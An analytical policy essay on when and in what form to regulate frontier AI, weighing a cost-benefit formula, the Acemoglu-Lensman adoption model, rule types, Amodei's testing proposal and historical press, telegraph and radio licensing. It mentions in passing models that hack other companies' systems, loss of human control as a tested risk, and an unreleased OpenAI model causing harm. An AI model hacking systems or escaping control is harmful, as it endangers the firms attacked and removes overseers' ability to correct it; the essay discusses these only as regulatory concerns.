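Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, has made the most direct argument that delay leads to overcorrection. In comments reported by PYMNTS, he called the June restrictions an overreaction to predictable concerns. He said that because officials had dismissed the risks, there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", and the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

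Khan describes a plausible mechanism that doesn't depend on public anger. A government that has not prepared uses whatever powers it already has, such as export controls, even if they fit the problem badly. Khan has a political reason to blame his successors, and he exaggerates a little, since the Commerce Department already had a small office that tested AI models. If he is right, the remedy is to build expertise early, which a government can do without making any rules.

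The timing fits a sudden increase in danger better than it fits accumulated anger. The White House changed course after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, not after a disaster, and the best-known incident came a month after the restrictions. Anger and actual harm seem to have mattered more in Congress. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), a statement from the sponsors of SAFE AI, cites models that "hack other companies' systems".

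The government may have been right about Fable, but its response wasn't necessarily proportionate to the danger. It restricted Fable before agencies were due to have the classified test ready, and without a way to measure the risk, it can't yet have known how much restriction was needed.

Company interests clearly affected some of the details. Lobbying probably helped shorten the review period, and Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after a backlash from safety advocates.

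But the capture theory does not explain the June restrictions, which hurt two of the industry's strongest companies. A rule designed to protect incumbents would have burdened newcomers instead. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers also put the heaviest duties on the biggest developers. The state's own interests are a more plausible explanation, because the order gives security agencies early access to powerful hacking tools and a say in who else has them. Protecting hospitals and banks from hackers is also in the public interest, though, so the same evidence supports the view that the government was responding to danger.

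So far, the jump in capability best explains when the government acted, and the government's lack of preparation may explain why it acted so crudely. This gives some support to the view that delay leads to overcorrection, but only to a version in which the harmful delay was in learning about the technology. The evidence also comes from only a few weeks in one country.

### What the next two years could show

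If the restrictions are a response to danger, they should ease for models of a given capability once companies have fixed the software flaws those models can exploit. Models that anyone can download will also eventually match Mythos, and then keeping an equally capable American model from the public would achieve little. Restrictions that continued anyway would meet the third test of overcorrection.

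If interests matter more, approval should depend on which company is asking. Researchers could compare how long companies wait for approval of models with similar abilities, and check whether those on good terms with the White House wait less. They can't do this while the framework and its test results stay secret. A law that exempted established developers, or let them choose their own auditors, would be further evidence that interests matter more.

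The best test of the view that delay leads to overcorrection would be a second shock like Mythos that affected several countries at once. Britain has had a government institute testing frontier models since 2023, and the EU has written rules and an office to enforce them. If Britain and the EU made small adjustments while the United States again used emergency powers, preparation would seem to matter. If all three imposed licensing within months, early action would seem to have made little difference.

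Congress may still pass nothing. Democrats take control in January, but Trump can veto their bills, and the Senate talks broke down even after a summer of incidents. If Congress passes nothing, the United States will have waited years and ended up without a heavy statute, much as it did with the telegraph. A court could also rule against the administration's practice, as one did against Hoover's radio licensing in 1926. Congress might again respond with a licensing law, and this time it could draw on MONITOR.

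## When and in what form to regulate frontier AI

A government that could regulate frontier models now or later has to weigh what it would learn by waiting against what the wait would cost. Waiting is better if

L > h + pX − qX

L is the gain from knowing more before writing the rules, h is the harm done while the government waits, and X is the harm an excessive rule would do. The chance of ending up with an excessive rule is p if the government waits and q if it acts now.

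For example, suppose L is 10, h is 3, X is 20 and p is 0.5. If q is 0.1, the right-hand side is 3 + 10 − 2 = 11, and acting now is slightly better. If q is 0.3, it is 3 + 10 − 6 = 7, and the government should wait.

The dispute over delay is about how p compares with q. On the delay view, p is well above q. On the interests view, rulers and firms get the rules they want either way, so p and q are about equal and the terms with X cancel out. People who expect fear to fade think p is below q. With these numbers, acting now is better only if p exceeds q by more than 0.35.

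The older cases don't show so large a gap. England after 1695 and the American telegraph industry both went decades without licensing, which suggests that p can be low, although Britain nationalised its telegraphs after waiting about twenty years. France banned private telegraphs within seven years, and Britain took control of radio before regular broadcasting began, so q can be high.

Those early governments wanted control, however, so an estimate of q based on them is probably too high for a legislature that wants a modest law. American states are a better guide. CSIS compared state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. In Washington, q depends on who holds office. Londono (2026) thinks, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that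 members of the new Congress want heavy-handed rules, but that a light law is possible because a bill must survive a presidential veto. If so, q may be lower now than it will be under the next president.

Early action can be right even if delay does not cause overcorrection. When p equals q, the choice depends only on whether L exceeds h, and h could be very large for frontier AI.

### Harm that nobody can undo

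Suppose waiting also brings a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. That raises h by 10, to 13, so acting now is better even if p and q are equal. Irreversible harm also reduces L, because a lesson learned from a disaster is worth less if it comes too late to use.

An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to climate policy. Waiting can be the better choice if scientists will soon measure how sensitive the climate is, but acting now is better once the exercise includes a large enough penalty for irreversible damage.

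*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might be dangerous. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

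In the model, a sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is proportional to μλη, where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Irreversibility is the only reason for caution in this model. If η were zero, a sector should switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one, since it could go back if things went wrong.

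In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average if it is. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Putting these figures into their formula gives the following results:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should have switched, if it improves 2.6 percent a year | Sectors that should have switched, if it improves 3.8 percent a year |
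| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 percent | None | None |
| 20 | 8 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 40 | 3 percent | 78 percent | 30 percent |
| 60 | 1 percent | All | All |

Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should take longer to spread through the whole economy. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay loses little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

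Acemoglu and Lensman's model is about how fast businesses should adopt a technology, not when legislatures should act, and they stress how uncertain the right figures are. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If people learn more from early use than from waiting, some experiments would be worthwhile. Still, the model gives a reason for early rules of some kind, because companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too quickly. One remedy they suggest is to bar the technology from the most dangerous uses until a set date and leave other uses unrestricted.

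*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) considers learning about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up can reveal the dangers but may be irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. Koh proposes a cap on scale that changes as information arrives from either source, and proves that such caps give the best worst-case result when a regulator doesn't know how the company learns or what it wants. With such a cap, a government can start regulating while it is still learning.

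Competition between companies doesn't always justify a rule. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can skip safety work to go faster, at the risk of a setback that wipes out their winnings. Suppose the prize is large and close, and skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, the developers as a group do better by taking it. Above 78 percent, they tend to choose safety without a rule. A rule helps only between those levels, where they race unsafely although all of them would be better off being careful. But this calculation counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If bystanders can be hurt too, a rule would be justified at lower levels of risk.

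### What each form of rule can do

X and q also depend on the form of the rule, because a mistake in a disclosure law does much less harm than a mistake in a ban.

| Form | What it requires of a developer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency duties | Publish safety plans and test results, and report serious incidents | Cheap, and officials learn from it | Can't stop a dangerous release |
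| Liability | Pay for harm it causes | Officials needn't predict the technology | Fails if the harm exceeds what the company can pay |
| Audits | Let outsiders check its models and safety work | Catches false or careless claims | Few people are both qualified and independent |
| Licence for each model | Get permission before each release | Can stop a dangerous release | Delays safe releases, and may miss harm during development |
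| Licence for the firm | Get and keep permission to do frontier work | Can cover development as well as release | Officials can threaten the whole business |
| Ban | Not build certain systems | Can prevent a harm that nobody knows how to control | Gives up the benefits, and is hard to define |

Suppose a transparency law would prevent a third of the harm in the example, or 1 unit, and an excessive version would do 2 units of harm instead of 20. Even if q is 0.3, the expected harm from excess is only 0.6 units, so the law is worth passing. That is true even if it does nothing to prevent a heavy law later, as long as it doesn't hinder learning.

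Liability is the main tool for people who would rely on the common law. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares it with rules set in advance and finds that the best approach depends heavily on the size of the potential harm relative to the technology's benefits. A practical difficulty is that a model's developer and the company that builds a product on it may blame each other. Some proposals would make developers buy insurance, but Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that insurers could set a price with so little past data.

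Lorica likes the idea of outside testing but worries about who pays for it. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage securities got top grades. There may also be too few auditors. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that private companies control much of the data and computing power that outside auditors need, and that enforcement will be weak if the only capable auditors work for those companies.

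Licensing the firm seems better suited to AI than licensing each model, because an accident can happen before a model is released. But firm licences give officials power over everything the firm does, as licence renewals did in American radio.

Bans are the hardest rules to write. Lorica asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would apply to a programmer who uses a coding agent to speed up a training pipeline. The proposed ban on superintelligence would go much further, and the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. Winter and Bullock add that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries. These objections are serious, but the case for a ban gets stronger if a system could do irreversible harm and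 no available test could show that it was safe.

### Amodei's case for binding tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that transparency had been the right policy until then but was no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety policy that when it fixed a list of requirements in advance, the ones that hardly mattered could take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list.

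Claude Mythos changed Amodei's view of what the law should do by showing that the risk to cybersecurity was real. The essay compares frontier models with aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. It proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

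Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and the evaluator would publish its conclusions. The framework lists several ways to restrain the agency in charge. For instance, the agency might have to sue to block a model, or might be allowed to act only on listed violations rather than its own assessment of the risk.

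That last restraint could prevent the agency from acting when it most needs to. If an independent and qualified evaluator found no significant danger, the agency could not block the model even if its own experts disagreed. The comparison with aircraft also overstates how well AI safety can be evaluated. Engineers have learned from a century of crashes what makes an aeroplane unsafe, whereas Anthropic itself calls the evaluation of frontier models a young discipline.

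Critics can also use Amodei's earlier argument against the new proposal, since a law built around four risks might miss a fifth. In answer, the framework says the requirements may need to change over time, and it calls for an agency to review each year which developers the law covers. But legislatures don't always give agencies that power, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* points out that existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, don't specify what new information should change the rules.

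Amodei also runs Anthropic, which the law would regulate. The size thresholds would exempt small newcomers, which counts against the suspicion that the plan protects incumbents. But Anthropic already publishes much of what the framework requires, so compliance would presumably cost it less than it would cost large rivals that don't publish it.

### Building expertise before rules

Winter and Bullock published *Radical Optionality* in April 2026, two months before Amodei's essay. They want the government to avoid burdensome rules for now and spend heavily on its ability to make good ones later. If AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they argue, almost any amount of public money is worth spending to improve the outcome, and policymakers should be more careful about harm to innovation than about the expense.

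Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give the government more information or more expert staff. Companies would report test results and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. The government would hire more experts and pay them better. Britain gives its AI testing institute roughly ten times as much money as the American one gets, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British amount far too little.

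In the formula, this plan should increase L, because officials learn more if they study the technology while they wait, and reduce p, because they would be better prepared for a shock. The American restrictions of June 2026 support the second point, since the government acted before its own test was ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) shows why staff matter even after a law is passed. It reviewed a proposal that would require a federal office to test each frontier model before release but let the developer go ahead if the office missed its deadline, so the requirement would mean little if the office had too few people.

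Winter and Bullock discuss the objection that a government with more power to regulate will use it. In British radio, for example, the Post Office used its licensing power to allow only one broadcaster. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that reporting rules and better hiring are hard to abuse. The reply is reasonable for those measures, because the Post Office did more damage through its licensing power than through its expertise. It is less reassuring about the flexible legal authority they also want agencies to have.

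People who think the danger is already here object that preparation alone won't stop a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock accept that binding rules may become necessary, but they don't say exactly what evidence should trigger them. Without an agreed trigger, a government could keep preparing indefinitely.

### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart, writing in December 2026, compare Washington's approach with what programmers call technical debt. A team that takes shortcuts to meet a deadline gets a working product sooner, but each new feature then takes more work to add, until the team has to stop and rebuild. Governments build up "regulatory debt" in the same way when they rely on laws written for other purposes instead of passing laws suited to a new technology.

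Their main example from 2026 is the use of export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The government lifted those restrictions and the ones on OpenAI's model within weeks, after informal negotiations. The public could not easily tell why the government had changed its mind.

Early American radio fits their account well, because Hoover had to manage broadcasting under a law written for ships and amateurs. But neglect doesn't always make the eventual law harder to write. After decades of delay, Congress regulated the telegraph simply by adding it to the work of an agency that already supervised the railways.

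Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would require safety tests, promote competition and protect personal data. They reason that AI depends on cloud computing, search engines and app stores, which Congress also failed to regulate. But such an agency would cover far more than the dangers of frontier models. That breadth would give more companies a reason to oppose the bill and officials more ways to put pressure on a company they dislike. Congress could reduce both problems by passing the frontier rules first and dealing with the other markets separately, though supporters of a broader law might then fear that their provisions would never pass.

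### Four safeguards and the older cases

A sunset clause limits the damage from a mistaken rule, but only if legislators don't renew the rule routinely. Legislators routinely renewed Britain's 1904 wireless law and the Federal Radio Commission's temporary powers. In 1695, however, a sunset clause helped to end English press licensing because the two Houses disagreed about renewal. A sunset clause for an AI law would therefore work best if each renewal required fresh evidence and a separate vote, rather than being bundled with many others in one bill. But if Congress were deadlocked when the law expired, the clause could end a rule that was still needed.

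The JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, also recommends sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until a set date or until a condition is met. Winter and Bullock favour a similar approach, in which a rule takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a particular ability. Legislators could then write strict rules calmly in advance without imposing them before they were needed.

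Narrow scope has a mixed record. The Mainz edict of 1485 applied mainly to German translations, but in 1529 the Empire required licences for all books. Scope can also grow without a new law, as when a British court decided that the telegraph monopoly covered telephones. With AI, a narrow definition can also quickly go out of date. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, warns that lawmakers tend to "define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency update the definition. A reasonable compromise is for the legislature to fix the list of harms and the agency to decide which models could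 cause them.

The case for limiting officials' discretion is stronger. The vague "public interest" test let American officials close radio stations over what their owners said, and the House of Commons complained in 1695 that nobody had defined an "offensive" book. But officials can also have too little discretion, as Hoover did when the frequencies ran out. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would leave officials room to act while making it harder for them to punish a company for its politics.

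Keeping incumbents from controlling entry may matter most. The Stationers' Company used its role in censorship to protect its monopoly, and the radio manufacturers who formed the British Broadcasting Company got a protected market for their sets. Several current proposals would give the AI industry a similar role. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, suggests that an industry-backed body under federal oversight set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. An article in Lawfare recommends a supervised body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

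Such a body would know more about the technology than most officials do. But as Ramzanali and Lenhart point out, FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and a government agency oversees it. Without a similar law and agency, an AI body run by the largest companies could set standards that only they can afford to meet. Letting it test models but not decide who may enter the market would reduce that risk. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, so a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

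Legislators also need advice that doesn't come from the companies. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972 and defunded it in 1995. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends restoring it or creating a similar office, because members now rely on lobbyists for advice.

### How AI differs from a press or a radio station

Approval before release is less reliable for AI than it was for books. A licenser could read a whole book and know what he was approving, though some did not bother. Nobody can examine a model that thoroughly, and its developers may not know everything it can do. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* describes how new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Regulators therefore need to keep monitoring a model after they approve it.

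Unlike an unpublished manuscript, an AI model can also do harm before anyone releases it, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. Rules that apply only at release would not cover this kind of accident, which is an argument for security requirements and for reporting incidents that involve internal models.

Mistakes with AI are also harder to reverse. A government could seize a printing press or take a station off the air, but it cannot recall every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) once a company publishes them or someone steals them. The irreversible harm in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is therefore more relevant to AI than to the older technologies.

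Frontier developers are easier to supervise than early printers in one respect, because there are fewer of them. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five, while London alone had 150 presses by 1705. The institute argues that with so few developers, a government could test the models itself, which might be faster than building a private auditing industry from nothing. AI doesn't depend on a limited set of frequencies as radio does, so a regulator has no similar reason to cap the number of developers.

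Having so few developers also makes it easier for officials to influence what the public reads. People ask chatbots about politics and religion, and an official who could delay a company's next model might be able to change the answers without a formal order. English licensers had to deal with hundreds of writers and printers, many of whom ignored them. Five large companies that need approval every few months would find it much harder to ignore officials.
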